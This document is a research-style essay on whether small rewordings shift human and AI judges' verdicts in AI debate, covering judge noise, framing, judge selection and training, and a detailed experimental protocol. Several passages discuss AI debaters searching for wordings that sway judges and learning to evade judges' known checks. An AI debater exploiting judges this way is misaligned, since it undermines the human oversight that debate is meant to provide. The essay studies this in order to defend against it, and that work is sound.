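*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes a tool that scores annotators partly by how well they agree with themselves. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) distinguishes this stability over time from agreement with other people and from accuracy. For example, a debate judge who always sided with the speaker who used more jargon would give perfectly stable verdicts, but they would often be wrong.

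### Whether unstable answers mean people have no opinion

Political scientists have argued since 1964 about why people's answers change. That year, Philip Converse studied people who had been interviewed repeatedly and concluded that many people "do not have meaningful beliefs" even on issues that politicians have fought over for years (quoted in Zaller and Feldman 1992).

Christopher Achen disagreed in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975). He estimated how much variation vague questions would produce and found that it could explain nearly all the inconsistency in the main earlier study. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder later averaged each person's answers to several related questions, which cancels some of the random error. They argued that this reveals stable opinions, at least on broad areas of policy (described in Freeder, Lenz and Turney, 2019).

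Jenke and King reject both explanations as the main cause. They think human decisions are partly random even when people have real preferences and the questions are clear. Part of their case is that instability has hardly changed since 1948, when a study of voters in Elmira, New York, found that between 11% and 33% of people gave a different vote choice a month later. The average in the new surveys is 23%.

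A flip rate of 23% could arise if everyone gave their usual answer 87% of the time, or if 46% of people answered at random and the rest never changed their answers. The second possibility is closer to Converse's view. Asking people four times would help to tell the two apart, because about 8% of people would split their answers two and two in the first case, compared with about 17% in the second.

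Difficulty and haste both make answers less stable. Almost nobody changed their answer to a question about gender, whereas 53% changed their answer to a long question about environmental regulation. The second question had seven possible answers, which explains part of the gap. When Jenke and King allowed people only two seconds to choose between candidates, about half of the answers changed, as would be expected from guessing. With six seconds, 26% changed. In a separate analysis without time limits, instability levelled off at about 22% after ten seconds, so more time didn't eliminate it.

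Jenke and King also tested whether people choose at random when they know the odds. In the first of eight experiments, they told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, then asked them to vote for four offices. Voting for A every time gives the best chance of a good result for each office, but 45% of people split their votes. Across all eight experiments, about half did something similar. Some may have wanted to spread their risk, which is different from being unable to give the same answer twice.

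This habit would make debate verdicts less accurate and less consistent. A judge who is 75% confident in one side, and whose confidence is accurate, would be right 75% of the time by always choosing that side. Choosing each side in proportion to confidence would lower this to 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%, and two verdicts on the same debate would differ 37.5% of the time. Asking the judge for a probability instead of a winner avoids the problem.

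### Remembered answers and real changes of mind

Asking a judge the same question twice measures occasion noise only if the judge has forgotten the first verdict and has learned nothing relevant since. Suppose 32% of verdicts would change if no one remembered their first, but half the judges remember theirs and repeat them. The experimenter will then see only 16% change and conclude that a typical judge gives their usual verdict 91% of the time, when the correct figure is 80%.

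Waiting longer makes people forget, but it also gives them time to think, learn or talk to someone. If 10 of 100 judges read about water filters between the two sessions and change sides for good reasons, the flip rate will be at least 10% even if there is no noise. More participants also drop out when the gap is long, and those who return may be more consistent than those who don't.

Surveys can avoid much of this trade-off by repeating a question moments later, with similar questions in between. Clayton and colleagues surveyed 9,472 people this way, and none mentioned the repeat, even when asked to explain their choices. A repeated debate would be harder to disguise, because someone who has just decided who stole a diamond necklace will probably remember their answer.

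A third reading can help identify real changes of mind, which should last. If verdicts are random, a judge whose first two verdicts differ has an even chance of switching again the third time, whatever the value of *p*. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 241 of their participants a third time. People who had changed an answer between the first two sessions were more likely than others to change it again. Only 16% said they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Most of the instability was therefore probably noise. Zaller and Feldman likewise report that political surveys with three or five rounds of interviews suggest nearly all changes in answers are random.

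Practice can also change judgments. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence in the same texts before and after a longer period of annotation. Some differences between the two sets of labels could reflect growing skill. Similarly, a judge who has read 50 debates may have learned to spot a trick that worked the first time.

### When more judges help

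Averaging several judgments reduces noise as long as the errors are independent. In the example with three judges, one reading has a noise variance of 64. If three judges are drawn at random from a large group with the same mix of noise, the average of one reading from each has a variance of 64/3, or about 21. Asking one judge three times reduces only the occasion noise, so the average has a variance of 24 + 24 + 16/3, or about 53. The standard deviation is 4.6 points with three judges and 7.3 with one judge asked three times, compared with 8 for a single reading.

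The fingerprint study offers some evidence that a second examiner catches more errors than the same examiner looking again. Examiners who had wrongly decided that two prints came from different fingers repeated 30% of those errors in the retest. Ulery and colleagues estimate that another examiner would have repeated only 19%. But examiners made this error on 8.8% of same-finger pairs, so a second examiner whose errors were independent would have repeated about 9%. Some pairs mislead many examiners, just as a confusing argument might mislead many judges.

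Pooling verdicts does not remove a shift that all the judges share. With a majority vote, the effect of the shift depends on how likely each judge was to be right before the edit. The table shows how often a panel reaches the right verdict if the judges vote independently and an edit makes each of them 10 percentage points less likely to be right.

| Judges on the panel | Each judge right 70% → 60% | Each judge right 55% → 45% |
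|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% → 60% | 55% → 45% |
| 9 | 90% → 73% | 62% → 38% |
| 49 | Almost 100% → 92% | 76% → 24% |

In the middle column, most judges are still right after the edit, so a large enough panel nearly always reaches the right verdict. In the last column, the edit turns a narrow majority for the truth into a narrow majority for the lie. It lowers the chance of a correct verdict by 10 percentage points with one judge and by 52 with a panel of 49.

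## Whether some judges are harder to move than others

Adding judges to a panel does not remove a shift they all share. Someone who runs debates might instead test candidates to find judges who respond less to wording, or train judges to respond less to it.

### Cognitive ability

General cognitive ability has little to do with susceptibility to framing when each person sees only one wording. Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, reported seven studies in which many classic biases, including framing effects, were uncorrelated with cognitive ability. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, an article from Stanovich's research group, specifies that this holds when different people see different wordings. The research used university students, who differ less in ability than the general public, which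 makes a correlation easier to miss.

Cognitive ability matters somewhat when the same person sees both wordings. Among 278 older adults in Sweden who rated both versions of 14 problems, those who scored higher on tests of reasoning and vocabulary tended to be more consistent, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.30.

LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, found the same pattern for *need for cognition* (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking). In their first study, each participant saw one version of each of several problems, and half had to justify their choices. The framing effects were substantial, and neither a high need for cognition nor having to give reasons reduced them. When participants saw both versions, those with a high need for cognition were more consistent. The paper concludes that thinking helps people follow a principle when they can detect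 that it applies.

Suppose that two wordings of an argument would draw different verdicts from 20% of people, whatever their ability. Suppose also that high-ability people notice 60% of the time that the wordings are equivalent, that others notice 20% of the time, and that anyone who notices repeats their first verdict. If everyone reads both versions, 8% of the high-ability group and 16% of the others will contradict themselves. If each person reads only one version, the wording affects both groups equally, because noticing the equivalence only makes people repeat a verdict that the first wording has already influenced.

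A debate judge may see one description of a result or both. A judge who reads only that the water "did not stay clean in 10 of 100 homes" has nothing to compare it with. If the opponent replies that it stayed clean in the other 90, an able judge can see that both sides are reporting the same result. Ability probably helps most when an opponent supplies the other description.

### Need for cognition and good arguments

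Need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy thinking, might still identify judges who respond to the strength of arguments. In 1983, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris reported that the difference between strong and weak arguments mattered more to people high in this trait. The finding became standard evidence for the elaboration likelihood model.

Many Labs 3, a large replication project, failed to reproduce it in 2016. Petty and Cacioppo replied that the replication had several possible limitations. Luttrell, Petty and Xu tested some of these and found the original pattern with a revised procedure but not with the Many Labs 3 procedure.

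*Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017) repeated that comparison in nine locations with 1,219 people. The revised procedure again produced the pattern, but the effect was much smaller than Luttrell and colleagues had found, and it was not statistically significantly larger than the effect from the Many Labs 3 version (*p* = 0.135).

The effect size was an *f*² of 0.025 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.056). By a rough calculation, the gap between people's reactions to strong and weak arguments widened by about 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in need for cognition. The link seems to be real but too weak to predict much about an individual judge. It also concerns sensitivity to an argument's content, and LeBoeuf and Shafir's first study suggests that judges chosen for high need for cognition would be as susceptible to framing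 as anyone else.

### Resistance to framing as a skill

A more direct approach is to measure resistance to framing itself. This requires showing each candidate both wordings, because we can learn very little about a person from one answer. In *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*, 118 of 190 people (62%) chose the option that their wording favoured. With groups of equal size, 50% would have done so even if the wording had no effect. The result implies a gap of about 24 percentage points between the two wordings, which could arise if the wording changed the choices of only 46 people. Those 46 would be among the 118, but one answer from each person isn't enough to identify them.

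Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff published a set of decision-making tasks in 2007 that includes a test of how much wording affects answers. People answer 14 questions on a six-point scale, do some other tasks, and then answer the same questions with the opposite framing (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018, *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence*). The smaller the average difference between their two ratings, the higher their score.

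Such a score is meaningful only if people who resist one framing problem also tend to resist the others. Researchers measure this with *Cronbach's alpha*, which is 1 if the differences between people are the same on every question. They usually look for at least 0.7. The table includes results from *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (Berthet, 2021).

| Test | Pairs of questions | Alpha |
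|---|---|---|
| Earlier version for young people, Parker and colleagues | 5 | 0.19–0.30 |
| Adult version, Parker and colleagues | 14 | 0.62–0.70 |
| First version, Berthet | 4 | 0.15 |
| Second version, Berthet | 8 | 0.74 |

Berthet's second version also gave the two halves of each pair different stories, so that people were less likely to recognise the pair. For example, a problem about an out-of-control autonomous vehicle became one about a train. The average framing effect rose from 0.22 to 0.94 points on the six-point scale. However, the participants were also different, and some people might really prefer different policies for cars and trains.

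A judge's resistance would also have to be stable over time. Berthet puts the retest correlations for the 2007 tasks at around 0.5. Parker and colleagues followed 146 people who took the youth version at 19 and the adult version at 30, and the correlation between their framing scores was only 0.17. Scores for overall decision-making competence were more stable, with a correlation of 0.50.

The youth version was so unreliable that it would have hidden much of any lasting trait. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, giving 0.17/√(0.19 × 0.70), or about 0.47. But with 146 people, the true correlation before this correction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.32, so the corrected one could be almost zero or close to 0.9. The Swedish adults took the same adult test twice, five years apart, and their scores still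 correlated at only 0.22.

Another problem is that the scoring counts occasion noise as susceptibility. Suppose framing has no effect on someone whose ratings vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point. Their two ratings will differ by 1.1 points on average, about the same as the average difference among the Swedish adults. Berthet instead subtracts a person's average rating under the gain wordings from their average under the loss wordings, because prospect theory predicts that people will take more risks under the loss wordings. Random differences in opposite directions then tend to cancel, but this scoring gave a lower alpha in both versions of the test.

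The test also gives a perfect score to anyone who chooses the same number every time. A test for debate judges would need edits that *should* change a verdict, such as replacing "most of the engineers" with "some of the engineers", to avoid selecting people who ignore the argument.

### Why a dependable effect can be a poor test

It may seem odd that framing is so easy to demonstrate in groups and so hard to measure in individuals. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, explain why this happens with many psychological effects. An experiment works best when everyone reacts in about the same way, but a test can rank people only if they react differently. Its reliability is

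variance between people / (variance between people + error variance + variance between sessions).

Suppose two edits to an argument each lower the probability that judges assign to the main claim. Suppose also that a single measurement of how far a judge moves has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that nothing else changes between sessions.

| | Average shift | Standard deviation of judges' true shifts | Reliability |
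|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 10 points | 1 point | 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10 |
| Edit B | 2 points | 6 points | 36/(36 + 9) = 0.80 |

Almost any experiment would detect the effect of edit A, but edit A would be a very poor test of which judges are resistant. Averaging 36 measurements of each judge would raise the test's reliability to 0.8, but the most resistant fifth of judges would still move by about 8.6 points, because judges hardly differ in their response to this edit. Edit B has a much smaller average effect but would be far more useful for choosing judges.

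Hedge and colleagues gave students seven standard laboratory tasks twice, three weeks apart. In one task, students saw a large letter made up of small letters, and they consistently identified the large letter faster than the small ones. The size of a student's advantage in the first session did not predict its size in the second (a reliability of 0). Across the main measures, reliability ranged from 0 to 0.82.

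These tasks mostly measured reaction times, so they don't establish how reliable a framing test can be. But *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, which reviewed 108 studies of individual differences in bias, notes that researchers have repeatedly found low reliability in framing tests.

Even a good framing test would measure only one weakness. When Berthet used reliable tests to measure framing, overconfidence and *outcome bias* (judging a decision by how it turned out), the correlations among the three were all between −0.10 and 0.08. In the earlier study, which used less reliable tests, the correlation between framing and anchoring was 0.05. A judge who isn't swayed by a reversed description may therefore be as vulnerable as anyone to a debater who keeps returning to one striking fact.

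### Physicians, trial judges and philosophers

An organiser could skip the psychological tests and recruit people whose jobs require careful judgment. The evidence on such people is discouraging.

In 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues tested 424 physicians, along with patients and students, using the figures on surgery and radiation for lung cancer that Tversky and Kahneman later discussed. Of the physicians who read survival rates, 84% chose surgery, compared with 50% of those who read death rates. This 34-percentage-point gap was no smaller than the one among patients.

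Trial judges did somewhat better. In 2001, Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich published a study of 167 US federal magistrate judges. Some read about a lawsuit from the plaintiffs' side, where settling meant a guaranteed gain, and others from the defendant's side, where it meant a guaranteed loss. About 40% of the first group and 25% of the second recommended settling. Guthrie and colleagues concluded that judges were less susceptible to framing than other people. However, the two versions involved advice to different parties, so they differed in more than wording.

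The same judges were as susceptible as other people to anchoring. They decided how much compensation to award in an injury case. Those who first had to rule on a baseless motion claiming the case was worth less than $75,000 awarded an average of $882,000, while the others awarded an average of $1,249,000.

Philosophers are a harder test of whether expertise protects people, because many of them already know the problems researchers use. In 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and other academics a version of the disease problem and a set of moral dilemmas in varying orders. The philosophers were just as susceptible to framing and order as the other academics. Those who said they were experts on these issues did no better, and neither did those who already had a stable opinion. Making people wait and encouraging them to consider other ways of describing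 the case did not reduce these effects either.

*Clarifying the reliability paradox* points out that unreliable measurement makes differences between groups look smaller. These studies could therefore have missed a modest advantage for experts, though a large one is unlikely.

Knowledge of the particular subject may help more than general expertise, as it did in the basketball experiment. Someone who knows how water filters usually perform might judge the filter debate better than a philosopher would. But debate is meant for questions where few such people are available.

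### Selecting and training judges

How much an organiser could gain by selecting judges depends on how well the test predicts resistance in actual debates. Suppose a debater's wording moves the average judge by 10 points, judges' true shifts have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the organiser hires the best-scoring fifth of candidates.

| Correlation between test score and resistance in debates | Average shift among selected judges |
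|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6.1 points |
| 0.3 | 8.3 points |
| 0.1 | 9.4 points |

The first row is close to the best that a test with a retest reliability of 0.5 could achieve. The real correlation is probably much lower, since the existing tests measure consistency between two wordings, while a debate judge often sees only one. No current test seems good enough to justify turning away four out of five candidates. Choosing judges who can spot manipulation is not promising either, since only 30% of those who read rewritten speeches in the detective experiment correctly named the rewritten side.

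Training has worked better, though mostly on other biases. In 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues trained people with either a video or a computer game that gave them practice and personal feedback. The game reduced the biases it covered by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. These biases included anchoring but not framing. In a later study by Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge, students who had received similar training were less likely to choose a biased solution to a business case, even though nobody had told them the case was connected with the training.

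For framing, a simple procedure may work better than a course. Shaheen Almashat and colleagues (2008) had students list the advantages and disadvantages of each medical treatment before choosing one, and the framing effect disappeared. LeBoeuf and Shafir got a different result when they asked people to justify their choices, perhaps because people can do that using only what they have read, while listing both sides makes them look for information that the wording leaves out. Almashat's experiment had only about 100 students, so the procedure needs a larger test.

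No published study appears to have trained people to judge AI debates and then measured whether rewording changed their verdicts less. Such a study would need to test kinds of edits the training had not covered, because a debater that kept training against the same judges would learn to avoid the tricks they recognised.

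## How to measure the effect of small edits on verdicts

An experiment on small edits can measure several things, and the five views make predictions about different ones. Researchers therefore need to decide what to estimate before choosing a design.

### Four quantities

Suppose researchers make the same kind of edit to five arguments, and the share of judges who accept each argument changes by +8, −6, +1, −2 and −1 percentage points.

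- The *average shift* is zero. A debater who made this kind of edit everywhere would gain nothing.
- The *mean absolute shift*, which ignores the direction of each change, is 3.6 points. It measures how much the wording matters.
- The *share of arguments that move by more than a stated amount* is 40% if the limit is 5 points. This matters most to someone who has to rely on every debate.
- The *excess flip rate* is how much more often a judge's verdicts differ between two versions than between two readings of the same version. Calculating it requires two verdicts from each judge.

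Chance inflates the mean absolute shift and the share of arguments that move. If 100 judges read each version of an evenly balanced argument and the edit has no effect, the measured shift will still average 5.6 points in absolute size. About 48% of such arguments will appear to move by more than 5 points.

Researchers can estimate the variance of the true shifts by subtracting the variance that chance would produce from the variance of the measured shifts. If the true shifts follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points, the mean absolute shift is 2.4 points, and about 10% of arguments shift by more than 5 points in either direction.

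### Why flip rates alone mislead

Suppose a judge chooses side A with probability *p* after reading the original and *q* after reading the edited version, and the two verdicts are independent. They differ with probability

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*).

If an edit lowers the chance of choosing A from 0.9 to 0.8, verdicts on the two versions differ 26% of the time, while verdicts on two readings of the original would differ 18% of the time. But if the starting chance is 0.5, verdicts on the two versions differ 50% of the time, no matter how much the edit changes that chance.

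| Chance of choosing A | Flips between versions | Flips on rereading the original | Flips on rereading the edited version | Excess over original | Excess over average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 → 0.8 | 26% | 18% | 32% | 8 points | 1 point |
| 0.8 → 0.9 | 26% | 32% | 18% | −6 points | 1 point |
| 0.5 → 0.6 | 50% | 50% | 48% | 0 points | 1 point |
| 0.5 → 0.8 | 50% | 50% | 32% | 0 points | 9 points |

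Some recent tests of AI judges subtract only the flip rate for the original. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) shows that this can understate an edit's effect but never overstate it, if chance changes verdicts equally often in both versions. The second row of the table doesn't meet that condition, because the edit makes the judge more certain and therefore more consistent. The excess there is negative as a result.

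Repeating both versions solves this problem. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 AI judges on 880 items, giving the judge's instructions in two wordings and sending each wording twice. They show that the rate of disagreement between wordings, minus the average rate of disagreement between repeats of the same wording, depends only on how much the judge's answer probabilities differ between the two wordings. With two possible answers, the result is (*p* − *q*)², where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the judge gives a particular answer under the first and second wordings.

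Because the shift is squared, a 10-point shift adds only one flip per 100 pairs of verdicts. Detecting that extra flip would take about 30,000 judges per group, whereas detecting the fall from 90% to 80% as an average shift would take about 200. Flip rates are more useful when an edit moves judges in opposite directions. If the probability of a given verdict rises from 0.5 to 0.8 for half the judges and falls from 0.5 to 0.2 for the rest, the average shift is zero, but the excess flip rate is 9 percentage points, which about 480 judges per group could detect.

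Inconsistent judges can also seem less sensitive to rewording than they are. When Bellibatlu and colleagues called one model directly, it agreed with itself on almost 100% of its ratings of summary coherence. When they ran it inside agent software, that fell to 68%, and the measured effect of rewording fell from 21 to 12 points. They now disregard any result from a judge that agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. That rule would be too strict for people, who repeat only about three quarters of their choices on comparable tasks.

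### One wording or both

If each judge sees only one version of an argument, memory of an earlier verdict can't influence their answer, but the study can't measure whether the same judge would change their verdict between versions. Each judge can still read several different arguments. *Spelling Errors and Shouting Capitalization Lead to Additive Penalties to Trustworthiness*, an experiment on online health information, used nine texts, each in four versions. Every participant rated all nine texts but saw only one version of each, with a mix of error types across the texts. Two unmarked practice texts came first so that participants could get used to the scale.

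Because every person contributes to several conditions, differences in people's overall generosity mostly cancel out. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) shows that such differences add nothing to the uncertainty about an effect when everyone takes part in both conditions.

Measuring flips requires each judge to read an argument only twice, in separate sittings. Researchers can randomly assign judges to four groups. One group reads the original twice, another reads the edited version twice, and the other two read both versions in opposite orders. The first two groups provide the repeat rates.

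### Editing each side in turn

If researchers test an edit only on better answers or only on worse ones, they can't tell whether it makes an answer more appealing to judges or helps them find the truth. Lukassen and colleagues added invented citations to one of two answers and asked AI models that return probabilities instead of text to choose the better answer. The typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer, and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. The models were less likely to choose whichever answer had the citation. If the experiment had added citations only to worse answers, they would have appeared to improve the models' accuracy in general.

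Editing each side in turn also requires fewer judges, because it doubles the difference in verdicts between the two groups. Detecting a 5-point effect takes about 390 judges per group this way, compared with 1,560 when one group reads an unedited debate. Unedited debates are still needed to check whether the edit helps both sides equally.

The order of the speakers needs the same treatment. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their test partly because it always showed the correct answer first, which made a judge that always chose the first answer look perfect.

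### Edits that should change the verdict

An experiment also needs some edits that should change verdicts, for the same reason that a test for choosing judges does. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked AI judges whether other AI systems' actions complied with a safety policy. They reworded the policy in ways that three annotators had certified as equivalent, and separately replaced a strict policy with a lenient one.

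Switching to a lenient policy reversed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe", so the verdicts depended on the policy. Rewordings that kept the same meaning changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the rate at which verdicts changed on identical repeats.

Adding text may also change verdicts, whatever the text says. When Lukassen and colleagues added a note about an AI assistant's supposed identity, the models changed about as many verdicts for identities such as "refugee" as for "software engineer". An experiment on jargon or repetition similarly needs a version with a neutral addition of the same length.

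### Telling judges the probability of a subclaim

The experiments above change the text. Researchers can test the theorists' idea of stability by instead telling judges how likely a subclaim is to be true and asking them about the main claim. For example, they could tell some judges that independent assessors see an 80% chance that most engineers judged the filter reliable, and tell others that the assessors see a 70% chance.

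A consistent judge's response follows from the laws of probability. Let *m*₁ be the judge's probability for the main claim if the subclaim is true and *m*₀ the probability if it is false. If the figure for the subclaim changes and nothing else does, then

change in main claim = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) × change in subclaim.

Suppose a judge assigns a 70% probability to the claim that the town should install the filter if most engineers judged it reliable, and 40% if they did not. Lowering the probability of the subclaim by 10 points should then lower the probability of the main claim by 3 points. The main claim's probability can never fall by more than 10 points, because *m*₁ − *m*₀ can't exceed 1. The ρ in the stability condition can exceed 1 only because several subclaims may be wrong at once, so researchers should also change several figures together.

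This design can show why a rewording changes a verdict. Suppose "inspected" lowers the judge's probability for the subclaim from 80% to 70%, and the probability for the main claim falls by 8 points. Only 3 of those points come from doubt about the subclaim, so the other 5 must come from something else, such as a poorer impression of the speaker. The main weakness is that judges may not believe the figures, so researchers should ask them afterwards for their own probability for the subclaim.

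### Arguments and edits are samples too

Researchers usually want to know about debates in general, but they can test only some of them. In 1973 Herbert Clark warned that language researchers were treating the words in their experiments as if no other words existed. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), by Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny, showed that the same mistake causes substantial bias in social psychology.

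Suppose an edit has no effect on average, but its effect varies across arguments with a standard deviation of 5 points. The table shows how often researchers would wrongly report an average effect if they allowed for chance differences between judges but not between arguments. The intended rate of this error is 5%.

| Arguments | Verdicts per version | Assumed standard error | True standard error | False positives |
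|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,560 | 1.8 points | 3.1 points | 25% |
| 4 | 9,800 | 0.7 points | 2.6 points | 59% |
| 40 | 1,560 | 1.8 points | 2.0 points | 7% |
| 40 | 9,800 | 0.7 points | 1.1 points | 19% |

Adding judges makes the mistake worse, because the researchers become more certain about an average that applies only to the arguments they tested. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found in simulations that the false positive rate can be ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases.

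A weakness of the detective experiment is that Liu and colleagues' main statistical model predicts each verdict from which side they had rewritten, without allowing for differences between the four stories. Its confidence interval therefore applies to other judges reading the same stories, not to new stories.

A stricter test would calculate one shift per story, then how often shifts of the same sizes would favour one direction at least as strongly if their signs were random. Four shifts have 16 possible combinations of signs, and two are all positive or all negative. Even if all four shifts had the same sign, *p* could be no lower than 2/16, or 12.5%. Getting below 5% would require at least six stories.

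Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, had AI models play shoppers and react to 50 wordings of a message about buying sneakers. They split the wordings into two sets that meant the same thing and tested for a difference between them. In some conditions, standard tests reported a difference more than 80% of the time, because a wording that appealed to one simulated shopper tended to appeal to others. A test that randomly reversed the sign of each wording's effect kept the false-positive rate close to 5%. In their simulations with a fixed budget, adding wordings usually improved detection more than repeating answers or adding shoppers.

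The usual remedy is to use mixed models, which estimate how much results vary between people and between materials. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* is a recent tutorial on these models. A replication should also use new arguments, and often more of them, as *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends.

The mix of easy and difficult arguments also matters, because an experiment with only close debates would exaggerate how often verdicts change. In all but two of the tests that Lukassen and colleagues combined, models changed 30% of the verdicts they had given with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those given with more than 90% confidence. Weng and colleagues chose one set of cases so that half were ambiguous and half were clear, according to human labels.

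### Random edits and edits chosen to work

An experiment should include random rewordings and wordings chosen by a search, all drawn from the same set of candidates. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether the chosen wordings work better because of the search or because they were written differently from the random ones.

Part of the best-scoring wording's score is due to luck, so researchers must test that wording on new judges who did not help choose it. They also need to report how many wordings they tried.

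AI judges could cheaply do most of the search for wordings that shift verdicts. Researchers can measure how well AI judges substitute for people by correlating the shift each wording causes in AI verdicts with the shift it causes in human verdicts.

### Sample sizes and evidence of stability

To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about this many judges in each group:

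*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Detecting a shift half as large takes about four times as many judges. A study needs fewer judges when the starting rate is 90% rather than 50%. For example, detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 680 per group.

A verdict may be unstable even if a study detects no shift. If 100 judges read each version and the measured shift is one percentage point, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −13 to 15. The result is not statistically significant, but the edit might have moved verdicts by 10 points.

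An *equivalence test* puts the burden of proof on the claim that an edit has little or no effect. Researchers choose the largest shift they would consider unimportant, such as 5 points, and test whether they can rule out shifts above 5 and below −5. They can if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those limits. The table gives the number of judges needed per group for an 80% chance of ruling out both.

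| Aim | 5 points | 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a shift of this size in verdicts, starting from 50% | 1,560 | 9,800 |
| Detect a shift of this size in the average stated probability | 250 | 1,570 |
| Show that the shift in verdicts is smaller than this, if it is really zero | 1,710 | 10,700 |

The second row assumes that judges' probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 points. All the figures are minimums because they leave out variation between arguments. If shifts vary between arguments with a standard deviation of 5 points, showing that the average shift is within 2 points of zero takes at least 54 arguments, even with unlimited judges.

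Lukassen and colleagues use a similar rule. They report a bias only if the whole confidence interval is above 5 points, no bias if the whole interval is below 5, and an unclear result otherwise. Of 88 combinations of a model and a test, 81 showed a statistically significant effect, but only 43 met the rule for a bias. The model with the fewest biases was the least consistent, and seven of its 12 results were unclear.

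Researchers have to set the limit before they see the data. Weng and colleagues set theirs at 5 points in advance, whereas Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge setting a 2-point limit after seeing their first judge's results. For debate, the right limit depends on how the verdicts will be used. A procedure that rejects a claim after a single loss in 190 debates needs a much lower limit than one that takes a majority vote.

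### A complete protocol

The following experiment would test all five views. UK AISI recommends small trials to improve the design of human debate studies, and this experiment should start with one to check the instructions and the reading time.

1. Collect 60 AI debates on questions with known answers, each about a different subject. In half of them, the truthful side's conclusion survives several wrong subclaims (ρ of about 4), and in the other half it needs all ten (ρ of 10). The debaters write at the same time, so that either can appear first.
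2. Write 100 rewordings of one subclaim for each side and discard any that fail a check on meaning. Pick one at random. Choose another by searching with AI judges and a separate panel of people.
3. Prepare six versions of each debate: unedited, random rewording, searched rewording, reversed description, reversed description with background figures on how comparable cases usually turn out, and weaker quantity.
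4. Recruit 2,500 people. Each reads six debates, one in each version. Randomly assign the order of the speakers and whether the truthful or the false side has the edit.
5. Ask for a probability, then a choice of side. Ask about the subclaims only afterwards, so that the questions don't draw attention to the edit.
6. A week later, have everyone reread two of their debates, the one they saw unedited and the one with the searched rewording. Half the time the text is the same as before, and half the time it changes to the other of these two versions.
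7. Tell another 1,000 people that the probability of one subclaim is either 60% or 90%, and ask for their probability for the main claim.

If the effect of an edit varies between debates with a standard deviation of 5 points, this experiment could detect an average shift of about 3.3 points towards or away from the edited side. If the true average shift were zero, the experiment would almost certainly rule out an average shift of more than 5 points in either direction. Ruling out one of more than 2 points would take about 7,900 people, even if the standard deviation were only 3 points.

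The experiment would be less precise about individual debates and could not identify which ones had shifted, since only about 42 people would read each version of each debate. It could roughly estimate how much the shifts vary between debates, mainly from the stated probabilities. If the true standard deviation of the shifts were 3 points, the estimated share of debates shifting by more than 5 points could be anywhere from almost zero to about 20%. The second sitting would detect an excess flip rate of about 3.4 points, which corresponds to a typical change of 18 or 19 points in each judge's chance of choosing a side.

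| View | Results in favour | Results against |
|---|---|---|
| Debate theorists | Rewording one subclaim moves verdicts less when ρ is 4 than when it is 10, and no more than the change in the subclaim's probability implies | Verdicts move as much in both kinds of debate, or move when the subclaim's probability does not |
| Framing psychologists | The reversed description moves verdicts by more than 5 points, even with the background figures | The shift is within 5 points, with or without the figures |
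| Critics of framing research | The reversed description moves verdicts, but the background figures remove most of the shift | The shift is as large with the figures as without them |
| Persuasion researchers | Random rewordings have an average shift within 5 points, and few debates move by more than that | Random rewordings often cause large shifts, even if they cancel on average |
| Those who expect debaters to exploit wording | The searched rewording gains at least 5 points more than the random one | The extra gain is reliably below 5 points |

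The weaker quantity should reduce support for the side that uses it. If it does not, small shifts elsewhere are no evidence of stability.

If random rewordings had almost no effect but the best of 100 gained 8 points, the result would support both the persuasion researchers and those who expect exploitation. A search that gained nothing would be harder to interpret, because it would suggest that a debater who chooses from 100 candidates gains little from rewording, but a trained system could search through many more.
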